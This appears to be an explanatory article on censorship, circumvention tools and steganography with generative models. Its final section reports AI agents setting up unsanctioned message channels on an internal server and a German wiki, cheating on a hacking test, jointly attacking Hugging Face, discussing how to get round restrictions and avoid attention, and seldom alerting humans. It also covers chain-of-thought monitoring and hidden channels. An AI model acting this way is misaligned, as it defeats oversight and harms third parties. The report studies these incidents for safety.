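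Ablove and colleagues did not see the filters' code, so the keyword lists are inferred from how the filters behaved. A classifier might also react to a bare pair of names, but one that could interpret the question should not have failed every time someone changed the spelling. The chatbots gave relevant answers to the altered questions, so these companies were running a crude filter in front of a model that could interpret the changed spellings.

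A company has sensible reasons to filter with a list. The filter has to be fast enough not to delay the reply, and a list gives the same result every time, which must reassure a firm that answers to a strict regulator. Neither reason is permanent, since models keep getting cheaper and faster. Qwen was already attaching topic labels such as "Politics" and "Censorship" to questions it let through.

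The study also describes services at one point in time, though they change often, and it covers questions to chatbots, whereas dissidents need to protect their messages to other people. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) suggests that at least the filtering of answers continues. In November 2026, the group asked nine models, four of them Chinese, about feminism in China, and twice text appeared on the screen and then vanished.

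### May 35th

Chinese internet users have long hidden their meaning by hand, with homophones, puns and allusions. One of the best-known examples is "May 35th", which refers to 4 June 1989, when the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. May has 31 days, so counting on to a 35th gives 4 June. Censors have long removed mentions of the day. Readers who know the history understand "May 35th" at once, but for a time filters looking for "June 4" missed it.

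Censorship now catches some coded phrases. Four of the five services that Ablove and colleagues tested blocked the question "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both forms of Chinese. DeepSeek also blocked the title of a song about the Grass Mud Horse, an imaginary animal that users invented to mock the censors and whose Mandarin name sounds like an obscenity. A code meant for the public has to be easy enough for strangers to work out, so censors can work it out too.

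Lists can also grow quickly. In September 2025, an open microphone at a military parade in Beijing caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. According to Law, one WeChat user said he sent a colleague a joke about "immortality" that stayed on his computer, vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. A second user tried the phrase with the same result. This evidence is thin, but it concerns a private message and a phrase that had recently been harmless.

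Law is fairly hopeful about the contest, and concludes that AI can't censor ideas that are missing from its training data. Repression makes people censor themselves or write in code, which leaves the state with fewer examples of open dissent to train its software on. Scholars call this the "authoritarian data problem", and simulations suggest that adding posts from foreign platforms doesn't fully solve it.

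That argument works best against classifiers that learn from sorted examples. A general language model has already been trained on a great deal of history, slang and wordplay, and the leaked prompt shows that an operator can simply tell it what to look for. In a small demonstration, Ablove and colleagues asked Kimi about "knat nam" and told it to reverse the letters of each word. The question passed the first filter. Kimi decoded the phrase as Tank Man, the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in 1989, searched the web for him, and then blocked its own answer. The question included the decoding method, which a censor's model would not have. Even so, a censor could have a model restate each message in plain words and then run the old keyword list over the restatement, which would probably catch many of the puns that now get through.

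A private code between two friends is harder for a censor to read, because nothing outside their conversation explains it. But the friends have to agree on it in advance, and it covers only the meanings they thought of. Steganography with a language model can hide messages they didn't plan for. The hidden message isn't in the meaning of the text, so a censor can understand every word of Alice's paragraph about dumplings without learning what the message says. Alice still has to read what the model writes before she sends it, since a stray reference to a forbidden subject could get the whole letter deleted.

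Steganography can't replace "May 35th", however. Bob needs the key, and a crowd of strangers doesn't have one.

### What encryption leaves visible

Alice could instead install Signal, a messaging app whose encryption prevents even its operator from reading what she writes. Her phone company would still see when she connects to Signal and how much data she sends. An encrypted web connection usually begins by sending the site's name unencrypted, and the firewall filters on that name, according to research that Ablove and colleagues cite. If the state can watch Bob's connection too, it can look for bursts of data that leave Alice's phone and reach his a moment later. After enough of them, it will have good reason to think the two are in touch.

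The choice of app can be incriminating on its own. After a failed coup in July 2016, the Turkish authorities prosecuted tens of thousands of people for using ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that they associated with the movement they blamed for the coup. A court convicted one of these people, a teacher named Yüksel Yalçınkaya, of belonging to a terrorist organisation. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated his rights, because its courts had in effect treated use of the app as proof of membership, regardless of what the messages contained. About 8,500 similar applications were pending before the European court. Turkish prosecutors had admitted in December 2017 that more than 11,000 phone numbers were on their list of ByLock users only because other software had redirected those phones to ByLock's server.

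In 2014, Ethiopian prosecutors charged a group of bloggers known as Zone 9 with terrorism offences and cited their training in encryption. They later dropped some of the charges, and a court acquitted the remaining bloggers of terrorism. Human Rights Watch took apart a police app used in Xinjiang, the home region of most Uyghurs, and reported in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) that the app marked 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the programs people use to get past the firewall.

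If Alice hid her message, it wouldn't create this sort of evidence in transit. When she sends Bob a paragraph about dumplings on WeChat, the state can still see that she knows him and when she wrote, but using the app isn't unusual, because nearly everyone does. If contact with a reporter is itself dangerous, she can post the paragraph publicly as a restaurant review for Bob to read. Encryption alone can't do that, because a block of gibberish posted as a review would attract attention.

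As Schroeder de Witt warned, none of this helps if the police search her phone. They could add steganography software to a list like the one in Xinjiang, and she would have to explain why her phone holds a file as large as a language model. Hiding messages is most useful to people whose government treats encryption as a sign of guilt. Where encrypted apps are legal and common, it is a lot of trouble for little gain.

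### Human rights and criminal use

In a 2015 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued that encryption and anonymity give people the privacy they need to form and express opinions, especially where the state is hostile. Any restriction on them must therefore pass the tests that apply to limits on speech. The first test, legality, requires a public law that defines the restriction precisely enough for people to know what it forbids and for courts to control the officials who apply it. The restriction must also be necessary, not just useful, for a legitimate aim such as national security or protecting the rights of others. It must also be proportionate, which rules out a measure if a less intrusive one would do.

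Kaye concluded that blanket bans on encryption fail these tests because they take protection away from everyone to reach a few. He accepted that a court might order someone to decrypt particular data, as long as the order is based on a public law, concerns a specific person and respects due process. The same reasoning seems to cover hidden messages, which serve the same purpose for people in greater danger. This reasoning has little legal force in China, which signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

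Police forces reply that criminals get the same protection. James Comey, then director of the FBI, complained in 2014 that investigators were "going dark" because they had the legal authority to read messages but no longer the ability. Criminals do use encryption. After French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service, in 2020, the operation led to more than 6,500 arrests within three years, by Europol's count. It also showed that police could still read some encrypted messages.

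There is evidence of criminal steganography, but much less of it. When the FBI arrested ten Russian agents in the United States in 2010, it described in court papers software that hid their reports in images on public websites. In 2011 German police arrested a suspected al-Qaeda member in Berlin and later found more than 100 of the group's documents hidden in a pornographic video on his memory card. In 2018 Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, hid files about the company's turbines in a picture of a sunset and emailed it to himself. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage in 2022. These cases involve spies and a terrorist suspect, not just ordinary criminals, and all of them used pictures or video rather than text. Successful hiding leaves no court record, so the known cases are a poor guide to the total.

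Hidden messages weaken Kaye's compromise, because a judge can order a suspect to decrypt a file only if someone knows that the file exists, and steganography is meant to prevent that. But investigators in all three cases reached the hidden material through a person or a device. The FBI had searched a suspect's home and photographed a piece of paper with a 27-character password on it. The German police had the memory card. General Electric began to monitor Zheng's computer because it noticed encrypted files there. Police with a warrant can still use these methods when a suspect's messages look ordinary, and so can police who search phones without one.

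## Tools for censored users and how censors answered them

Most people who live under censorship want to open a news site or use an app that the state blocks, not send a secret to a reporter. They get past these blocks with programs called circumvention tools. The most familiar kind is a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts the user's internet traffic and sends it through a server abroad that fetches the blocked pages. The censor can't read this traffic, but he can block the server once he recognises it. Developers have therefore spent years disguising these connections, and censors' responses are good evidence of what a state does when it suspects hidden traffic but cannot prove it.

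### Tools with millions of users

Swissinfo, citing the independent Levada Center, reports that nearly 40 per cent of Russians turned to VPNs after Russia began to slow down YouTube in July 2024. Psiphon's *To Russians with Love* (2026) reports that Psiphon, a free circumvention tool, had more than 9.5 million users in Iran on 30 January 2026, over a tenth of the population. Within two weeks, about 200,000 Iranians abroad had signed up to run Conduit, an app that turns a spare phone into a relay for other people's traffic, and their devices carried nearly half of Psiphon's traffic to Iran. Tor, the best-known anonymity network, averaged over 4 million users at any given moment between January and September 2026, according to *Tor is Powered by you* (arturom, 2026). Both organisations published these counts in appeals for support, and Tor's includes people in countries without censorship,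 so the counts are a better guide to the scale of use than to the exact number of censored users.

Tor sends each connection through several volunteer-run relays, so that nobody can learn both who the user is and what she is reading from a single relay. The list of relays is public, and as the Tor Project's *Domain Fronting Is Critical to the Open Web* explains, a government can download it and block every address on it. Tor therefore also has bridges, relays that aren't on the list. A user gets a bridge's address from a website, by email or from a friend.

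Censors can request bridge addresses just as users can. *The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013), a study of disguised traffic, reports that Chinese censors spent several weeks collecting addresses from Tor's website by hand and also blocked those that Tor gave out through Gmail. By 2011 they could find a new bridge in less than ten minutes. When someone in China connected to a suspicious address abroad, other computers in China connected to it too, to check whether it responded like a bridge. In the same year, Iran blocked all Tor traffic for several weeks after its censors noticed that Tor set up its encryption with a slightly unusual number.

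Tools therefore need to disguise their traffic as well as use a secret address. Developers have tried scrambling the traffic so that it resembles nothing the censor knows, imitating a permitted program such as Skype, and sending the traffic through a service that the censor doesn't want to block, such as Google. Some tools combine these strategies. According to TechRadar's *'Iranians are resilient; they always find ways to speak'*, Psiphon can make its traffic look like either random noise or common web traffic.

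### Imitating Skype

SkypeMorph was a disguise for Tor. The user's program and the bridge both logged in to Skype and exchanged addresses and encryption keys in text messages. The user's program then rang the bridge, as if for a video call, and hung up. After that, both sides closed Skype and sent Tor traffic directly to each other, in packets with the sizes and timing of a video call. (Packets are the small pieces into which the internet divides all data.)

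Houmansadr and colleagues showed that SkypeMorph's imitation of a Skype call would not fool even someone who ran a single Wi-Fi hotspot. A real Skype call has a second connection that controls the first, and SkypeMorph left it out. Adding a fake one would not have helped much, because the two connections in a real call react to each other. A censor can also drop a few packets or send a faulty request and watch the response, since every real program handles errors in its own way. StegoTorus, which disguised Tor traffic as visits to a website, did not behave like any known web server.

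An imitator has to copy every quirk and bug of a particular version of a program, because a censor needs to find only one discrepancy. A partly successful imitation can be worse than none. Recognising plain Tor from its traffic patterns took a fairly sophisticated analysis of several connections, but SkypeMorph could be recognised from a short stretch of one. Houmansadr and colleagues advised developers to run the real program and hide their data inside it. The FreeWave system hid data in genuine Skype calls, and SWEET hid it in emails.

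### China's rules for random-looking traffic

Shadowsocks, VMess and Obfs4 are widely used tools that encrypt every byte they send so that a filter finds no fixed pattern to match. But ordinary encrypted web traffic starts with a readable exchange in which the browser and the server agree on how to encrypt the rest. A connection that is random from its first byte is therefore unusual.

From May 2019, China's firewall used the length and randomness of the first packet to pick out possible Shadowsocks servers, then probed them to confirm the suspicion. Developers redesigned their servers so that probes would not identify them, and by September 2020 the tools worked again. On 6 November 2021, two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, users reported that their servers had stopped working. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*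 (Wu, Sippe and colleagues, USENIX Security 2023) explains that the firewall was now blocking connections as they happened, based on the first packet alone, without first probing the server.

Wu and colleagues worked out the firewall's rules by sending test data from computers in China to computers in the United States. In one test, each packet consisted of a single byte repeated 100 times, and they tried all 256 possible bytes. The firewall blocked 40 of them. Each of those 40 had exactly four 1s among its eight bits, which is the average for random data. Another 30 bytes also have four 1s, but they are printable characters, such as letters and digits, which the firewall let through.

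Further tests showed that the firewall used at least five rules to recognise innocent traffic and blocked whatever met none of them, instead of identifying circumvention tools directly.

| Feature of the first packet | The firewall lets the connection through if |
|---|---|
| Number of 1s | there are at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 per byte, on average |
| Opening | the first six bytes are all printable characters |
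| Share of printable characters | they make up more than half of the packet |
| Longest run of printable characters | it is longer than 20 bytes |
| Protocol | the opening matches HTTP or TLS, the usual protocols of the web |

Google Chrome's opening message averages only 1.56 ones per byte, so it passes easily. A packet of 200 random bytes will almost never average far enough from 4 to satisfy the first rule.

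These rules also catch some innocent traffic. Wu and colleagues applied them, without blocking anything, to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder, where they expected almost no one to be using circumvention tools. The rules would have blocked about 0.6 per cent of the connections. If one connection in a thousand belonged to a circumvention tool, the firewall would block about six innocent connections for every circumvention connection.

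China limited this damage in two ways. It applied the rules only to certain data centres, mostly those renting cheap servers to individuals, which left 98 per cent of the 5.5 million foreign addresses in the study unaffected. It also blocked only about 26 per cent of the suspicious connections to those data centres, apparently at random. Even at that rate, someone who opened ten such connections had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting them all through, and after a block the user could not reach the same server on the same port for three minutes.

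Each rule also suggested a way to avoid being blocked, such as starting a tool's first packet with six printable characters. Wu and colleagues told developers what they had found, and from January 2022 Shadowsocks, Psiphon and others adopted countermeasures that reportedly still worked in China in February 2023. In a later talk under the same title, Wu said this form of blocking stopped on 15 March 2023. It is unclear whether China has revived it since.

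In October 2022, less than two weeks before a party congress, the firewall also began to block tools that disguised their traffic as TLS, the encryption that ordinary websites use. Wu's timeline lists these changes alongside political events. The blocking of random-looking traffic ended two days after the parliamentary session that gave Xi Jinping his third term as president. The censors may accept more false alarms at politically sensitive times, but China has many political meetings, so a few matching dates are weak evidence for this.

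The firewall has since gone further, at least briefly. The research index of Lantern, another circumvention tool, lists an analysis of an "unconditional" block of port 443 on 20 August 2025. That port carries nearly all encrypted web traffic.

### Domain fronting

The third strategy relies on collateral damage, the legitimate traffic that a censor must block along with a circumvention tool. Its most successful form was domain fronting.

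An encrypted web connection includes the name of its destination twice, once in the unencrypted opening message and once in the encrypted request. At Google and Amazon, different parts of the system handled the two names, and the names did not have to match. So a user in Egypt could put google.com in the opening message and the address of a Signal relay in the request. The censor saw a visit to Google, and Google's servers passed the request to Signal.

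Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates all blocked direct access to Signal. *A letter from Amazon* (moxie0, 2018), a post on Signal's blog, explains that they would have had to block google.com as well to stop the fronted version. None of them did, and the app kept working there for about a year and a half without users having to change any settings. Tor had a similar disguise, called meek.

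Fronting through Google did not work in Iran because Google interpreted American sanctions as barring it from processing requests from there. In early 2018, policy organisations pressed Google to change its mind. According to moxie0, this drew the attention of Google's leadership, who began to ask whether they wanted to provide cover for sites that whole countries were trying to block. A month later, Google gave Signal 30 days' notice that it would end fronting altogether.

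Signal then planned to use Souq.com, an online shop that Amazon owned. Signal's code is public, so someone noticed the change and posted it on a popular forum, where Amazon's staff saw it. Amazon threatened to suspend Signal's account and announced technical changes that would stop fronting for everyone.

Google and Amazon gave different reasons for ending domain fronting. Sophos' *Google and Amazon put an end to censorship dodging domain fronting* (2018) reports that Google said fronting had never been a supported feature and had worked only because of "a quirk of our software stack". Amazon mentioned malware, whose authors can use fronting to hide where their programs send data, according to Bateyko (2018), in *Week in Review*. That concern is fair, and Amazon also had reason to object to others using the name of its shop as a disguise.

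The digital rights group Access Now identified about a dozen human rights tools that had relied on Google for fronting. The Tor Project moved meek to Microsoft's servers and expected to lose those soon as well. The censors "didn't have to do anything but wait", moxie0 wrote. Collateral damage had protected users from their governments, but it couldn't stop a company from deciding to no longer allow fronting.

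### What censors are willing to break

Some governments accept far more damage than Egypt did. When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, it blocked so many internet addresses that it disabled some people's water boilers, according to Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026). Russia gave up but has since acquired better equipment. It now uses deep packet inspection, which examines the content and patterns of traffic as well as its destination, and it shuts off mobile internet across large areas. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) described intensifying blocks on VPNs and the removal of VPN apps from app stores.

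Iran has cut off most of the internet several times. A shutdown in January 2026, during protests, lasted two and a half weeks. Another began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked the country, and lasted 88 days, according to *'Celebrating this partial restoration is not right'* (Castro, 2026). An economist told DW that, by official figures, the losses were about 37.7 million US dollars a day. At that rate, the losses over 88 days would total about 3.3 billion dollars.

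Disguising traffic doesn't help much when there is hardly any other traffic for it to resemble. During a shutdown in June 2025, Psiphon kept 1.5 million Iranian users online, about a third of its usual number, according to Filterwatch (2025), a group that monitors Iranian internet policy. Psiphon's record day in January 2026 came as that month's shutdown was easing. Traffic on Snowflake, a Tor disguise that uses volunteers' browsers as relays, surged at the same time and returned to normal by the end of February, according to Snowflake Daily Operations (2026).

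During the January shutdown, some Iranians relied on each other instead. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes volunteers who shared satellite connections with thousands of people and used the domestic network, which still worked, to provide messaging for hundreds of thousands and possibly millions. Russia seems to be preparing similar restrictions. The Anti-Corruption Foundation, which Alexei Navalny founded, mentions tests in Moscow of a "whitelist internet", on which only approved services work.

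How much ordinary internet use a censor will disrupt depends on the country and the time, but none of these governments waited for proof that traffic was evading censorship before blocking it. China's firewall blocked traffic because it looked random, and Iran blocked almost everything. A mathematical guarantee that nobody can distinguish a hidden message from ordinary machine-written text therefore offers limited protection against a censor willing to block both.

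### Collage and CADENAS

A shutdown that spares domestic services would, in principle, suit steganography, since a hidden message can travel on any service that lets people post. Collage, a tool that Sam Burnett, Nick Feamster and Santosh Vempala published in 2010, hid messages in photographs and other material that users posted to ordinary websites. Sender and receiver agreed beforehand on a set of innocent tasks, such as looking at certain kinds of photographs, that would lead the receiver to the right posts. The censor could stop them only by blocking the whole photo-sharing site. However, Collage hid messages with methods that experts could already detect in 2010, as Burnett, Feamster and Vempala acknowledged.

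*Subverting Censorship*, from the American research company Galois, describes the company's CADENAS as an Android app for pro-democracy activists. The app hides a message such as "Meet at dawn" in innocuous text from a language model, using the kind of method described earlier. The user can post the text, email it or copy it out by hand. The receiver must know where to look and have both the key and the opening words that the user gave the model.

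Galois says its prototype's text appears indistinguishable from other machine-written text, and it would like the text to pass for human writing, but it gives no test results. Bauer, Howes and colleagues at the University of Florida, where Galois also has partners, tested a similar system in *Passing Covert Messages on Public Platforms* (2021). The system used GPT-2 to write posts for sites such as Twitter, and they assumed a censor who could see everything on the site. They describe their evidence of its security as heuristic, meaning that it came from experiments and not from a proof.

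### Assemblage

*Assemblage* (Jois, Ruiz and Kaptchuk, 2026) presents the most complete test of a steganographic tool for censored users. Gabriel Kaptchuk also worked on Meteor, the text method from 2021. Assemblage follows Collage's general plan but hides messages in AI-generated pictures, which users post on a forum where people already share such pictures.

The hiding method, Pulsar, works with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. It uses the encrypted message to supply some of that randomness. As with text, the security proof compares the pictures only with the same model's ordinary output, according to a forum summary of *Assemblage* that its authors reviewed in draft. The pictures are therefore safe only where people expect to see that model's output.

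Alice's computer saves time by preparing a stock of half-finished pictures before she writes a message. Each takes about 9.5 seconds to prepare on a recent laptop and fills 5.6 megabytes of disk space. The software discards the few that turn out to be unusable. When Alice writes a message, the software compresses it and divides it into blocks. It adds spare blocks with an erasure code so that Bob can rebuild the message from a subset of the pictures, in any order. It then finishes one picture for each block, in about 4.4 seconds, and Alice posts them.

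Bob has the same key, so his computer can prepare the same half-finished pictures. A finished picture looks much the same whatever message Alice puts into it, so Bob's software reduces every new picture on the forum to a short fingerprint and compares it with the pictures he has prepared. To the forum and the censor, he appears to be looking at AI art. Each comparison takes about a thousandth of a second, so checking a day's posts on Reddit's AI art forum, about 150 pictures, takes less than a second. He then decodes only the matches, which takes about 4.2 seconds each.

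Jois and colleagues measured how long it took to send 300 English words with four image models.

| Subject of the pictures | Average hidden bytes per picture | Pictures Bob needs | Pictures Alice makes | Seconds to send | Seconds to receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches and other places of worship | 618 | 4 | 6 | 79 | 19 |
| Celebrity faces | 418 | 5 | 8 | 94 | 21 |
| Bedrooms | 376 | 6 | 9 | 116 | 27 |
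| Cats | 369 | 13 | 20 | 257 | 56 |

The sending times include preparation, so a user with a stock of half-finished pictures would be faster. They don't include posting time. Cat pictures do badly because their capacity varies so much that the researchers assumed only about 106 bytes for each, to be safe. The 300 words were random, which made them hard to compress, so ordinary prose would probably need fewer pictures.

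Next they posted pictures containing hidden messages to eight real platforms and tried to recover the messages using a second account. This worked on DeviantArt, Discord, Imgur, Reddit, Telegram and X, though it sometimes took a little care. On Discord, for example, saving a picture through the browser often gives a shrunken copy of about 30 kilobytes that no longer contains the message, but the site's download button gives the original, which is about 300 kilobytes.

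Assemblage failed on WeChat and Rednote, the two Chinese platforms in the test, because both compress pictures and offer no way to get the original. Compression discards detail that the eye doesn't miss, and the hidden message is in that detail. China blocks several of the other platforms tested, including X, Reddit and Telegram, so Alice would need an ordinary circumvention tool to reach them. If she has a tool that works, she can often use Signal instead. She would still have a reason to use Assemblage if she wanted to hide that she and Bob were in touch.

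### Pictures or text

Jois and colleagues chose pictures because text can hide too little data. They say methods such as Meteor and Discop need hundreds of words of cover text to hide a message of about 100 bytes. People rarely post long texts on social media, and long AI-written texts are even rarer, whereas AI pictures are common.

The newest text methods do somewhat better. At the rate that Yan and Murawaki reached with Llama-2, 100 bytes would take about 220 tokens, or roughly 170 words. That is still long for a social media post, and the contents of one average church picture would take over 1,000 words. The argument is also weaker outside social media, where a 170-word restaurant review or email to a friend is not unusual.

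Text has one large advantage over pictures because WeChat doesn't compress it. A platform can usually damage a picture without annoying anyone, but users would notice if it reworded their messages. For people who can reach only domestic platforms, text may be the better choice despite its low capacity.

### What can go wrong

Alice and Bob need a shared key before they start. Signal's users don't have this problem because the app sets up keys for them. Cryptographers have designed steganography that works without a shared secret, but it isn't yet efficient enough for ordinary pictures and text. Jois and colleagues suggest some workarounds. A journalist could agree on a key at home before travelling to a repressive country. Where censorship comes in waves, people could exchange keys during calm periods. They could also use another secret channel once to send the key. None of these helps a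 dissident who wants to contact a reporter she has never met.

Alice's account also has to look ordinary. Somebody who joins an AI art forum, posts six pictures of churches and disappears will stand out, and some forums don't let new accounts post at all. Alice would have to post ordinary AI pictures for some time first. Every forum also has its own habits. Reddit's AI art forum asks for a title, a caption and a category, and a cartoon would look odd in a group devoted to realistic film scenes. The researchers had ChatGPT write their captions, and found them too polished until they asked for short, simple ones and gave it an example. If a forum became known for hidden messages, its other members might also come under suspicion without having agreed to that risk.

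Altering a post usually destroys the message hidden in it. The erasure code in Assemblage can recover a message when some pictures are missing, but a censor who compresses every picture on a platform ruins the hidden data in all of them. This may be unintentional, since WeChat and Rednote may well compress pictures just to save money.

Alice's phone may be the greatest danger to her. If the police seize it and find the key, they can decode any of her pictures that are still online, unless the software replaces its keys and destroys the old ones. A stock of 30 half-finished pictures takes up about 150 megabytes and has no innocent purpose.

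A state can sometimes find out what is on a phone without seizing it. Russia promotes its own messaging app, MAX, which had 77.5 million monthly users in February 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026), experts said in March that the app had repeatedly tried to contact WhatsApp and Telegram addresses and may have checked whether the phone was using a VPN. MAX denied this. If an app that millions of people need can check for VPNs, its makers could probably make it look for signs of other forbidden software, depending on what the phone's operating system allows.

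### How many people hide messages

There is no evidence that many censored people use steganography of this kind. Neither Galois nor the Assemblage researchers report any users, and Jois and colleagues say that hiding messages in AI-generated material has not yet moved from academia into practice.

A tool for hiding messages would be hard to keep secret if it had a million users, even though individual messages may escape notice. People would have to download it from somewhere and ask for help when it failed, and governments would complain about it or ban it, as they do with VPNs. Psiphon and Tor have millions of users despite being publicly known. A small group with a private tool could remain unknown, so the true number of users is probably small but not necessarily zero.

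Steganography also carries too little data for what most users of circumvention tools want. A two-megabyte web page would fill more than 3,000 church pictures. Hidden messages are useful for a name, a place or a short report. They would mainly suit people who can't safely have an encrypted app and people who can reach only a list of approved services. Both groups would need a tool that keeps working on a platform like WeChat and leaves little trace on a phone, and no such tool is known to be in use.

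## Unsanctioned communication between AI agents and the safety case for detection

Few censored people seem to send hidden messages, but AI agents have already built unauthorised channels on a large scale. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages on one of the company's internal servers and on a neglected German website. They wrote the messages in the open, where anyone who looked could have read them. The incidents are strong evidence that operators need to watch their agents, but much weaker evidence that operators need to detect steganography.

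### The argument for reading what agents write

Companies supervise AI agents largely by reading the messages they send each other and the reasoning they usually write out before acting, known as the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, describes this written reasoning as a rare opportunity for safety, because advanced agents are otherwise opaque, but warns that the opportunity may be fragile. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), regulations and company policies all assume that people can understand what agents tell each other.

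Suppose a company runs three agents. One finds an old password while tidying files, another knows which system the password opens, and a third has permission to send files to customers. An overseer who checks each job separately sees nothing alarming. But if the agents can share what they have, they can steal data together. The overseer's best chance of stopping them is to read the messages in which they plan the theft, and he loses that chance if they use a channel he can't read.

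Each step in this safety argument for detecting hidden channels is plausible, but the overseer loses only one safeguard. He can still see what the agents do, such as opening a system they have no reason to open, and he may be able to read their reasoning. An agent that sets out to hide a message will probably reason about it first, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought could catch the plan even if the message is undetectable.

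That second safeguard is getting weaker. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in how much the chain of thought reveals. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought. When operators can learn less from an agent's reasoning, they depend more on its messages and actions.

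### The message board inside OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should keep them off the internet and, in most cases, away from each other. Many tasks involve installing software, so the agents could still reach an internal store of software packages, and they discovered that they could leave notes there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note to 12 May, when an agent in training asked whether anyone had found a missing file. The agent's reasoning shows it didn't expect this to work.

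By early July, agents were using the store so heavily that it broke down. Staff rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and restarted the tests. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that could not solve its task posted a request for help, and 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied what happened next. They found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

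The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating. But they had read about the test online and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

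Agents used the board to do things none of them could have done alone. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot observe its own scoring. Some agents that were about to finish risked failing their own tasks by arranging for information about the scoring to reach the board after they stopped. Others took on jobs from a coordinating agent that sent out hundreds of assignments.

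The incident therefore supports the claim that agents can achieve more by pooling their efforts. It supports less strongly the claim that each agent's part looks harmless, because breaking into another company is alarming no matter which agent does it. When OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer on some of the records, the reviewer flagged many dangerous actions.

No agent told a human what was going on. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six cases of an agent considering it. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, and one vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading joined in.

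### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents were also writing on DseWiki, a German programmers' site that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reports more than 15,000 edits by agents, and other counts reach nearly 20,000.

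These agents were looking things up on the web, not practising hacking. The researchers who found the edits, quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), said the agents were supposed to read the internet but not write on it. The agents used the wiki mainly to ask each other for answers, but some messages discussed how to get round OpenAI's restrictions and avoid attention.

The wiki did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but it is more worrying in one respect, because searching the web is ordinary work for an agent. A test that asks agents to break into software, by contrast, might be expected to produce some break-ins.

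Volunteers have since searched for similar sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that one group found likely agent activity on at least 14 of them, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and many have not been independently confirmed. The volunteers can read the posts but usually can't tell which company ran the agents.

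### How the two channels came to light

The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the two channels overlapped in time. Most of the following timeline comes from his dates for the wiki and OpenAI's dates for the message board.

| 2026 | Message board | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| May | 12 May: first note. Late May: a team at OpenAI sees an agent using the board | 24 May: agents start posting lists of links |
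| June | Agents keep using the board | 2 June: a moderator removes posts as spam. 16 June: a week of about 13,000 edits begins. 22 June: activity stops |
| July | 4 July: the package store breaks down. 8 July: agents start a new board. 10–13 July: attack on Hugging Face. 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the break-in. 19 July: OpenAI's security alert. 21 July: OpenAI discloses its role | 1–2 July: last burst of edits |
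| August | 26 August: OpenAI and the outside investigators publish reports | Late August: outside researchers find the edits |
| September | | 4 September: the researchers publish. 5 September: OpenAI responds |

In both cases, somebody noticed the activity early but didn't see its importance. The managers who handled the July breakdown didn't know about the board their colleagues had seen in May. The wiki's moderator thought the posts were spam. Representative Greg Casar complained in a letter to OpenAI that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company let its tests continue each time.

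The alert on 19 July was a response to unusual use of login credentials, not to anything the agents had written. Hugging Face had shut the agents out of its systems six days earlier. OpenAI's staff connected the two events on 20 July.

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the wiki edits while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. The edits came faster than any person could type, and about half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. OpenAI had probably known about the agents for some time. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses connected with the company. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI's statement did not say when it learned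 of the agents.

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing some of its training and locking away the model mainly responsible. It now requires automatic monitoring of the chain of thought whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

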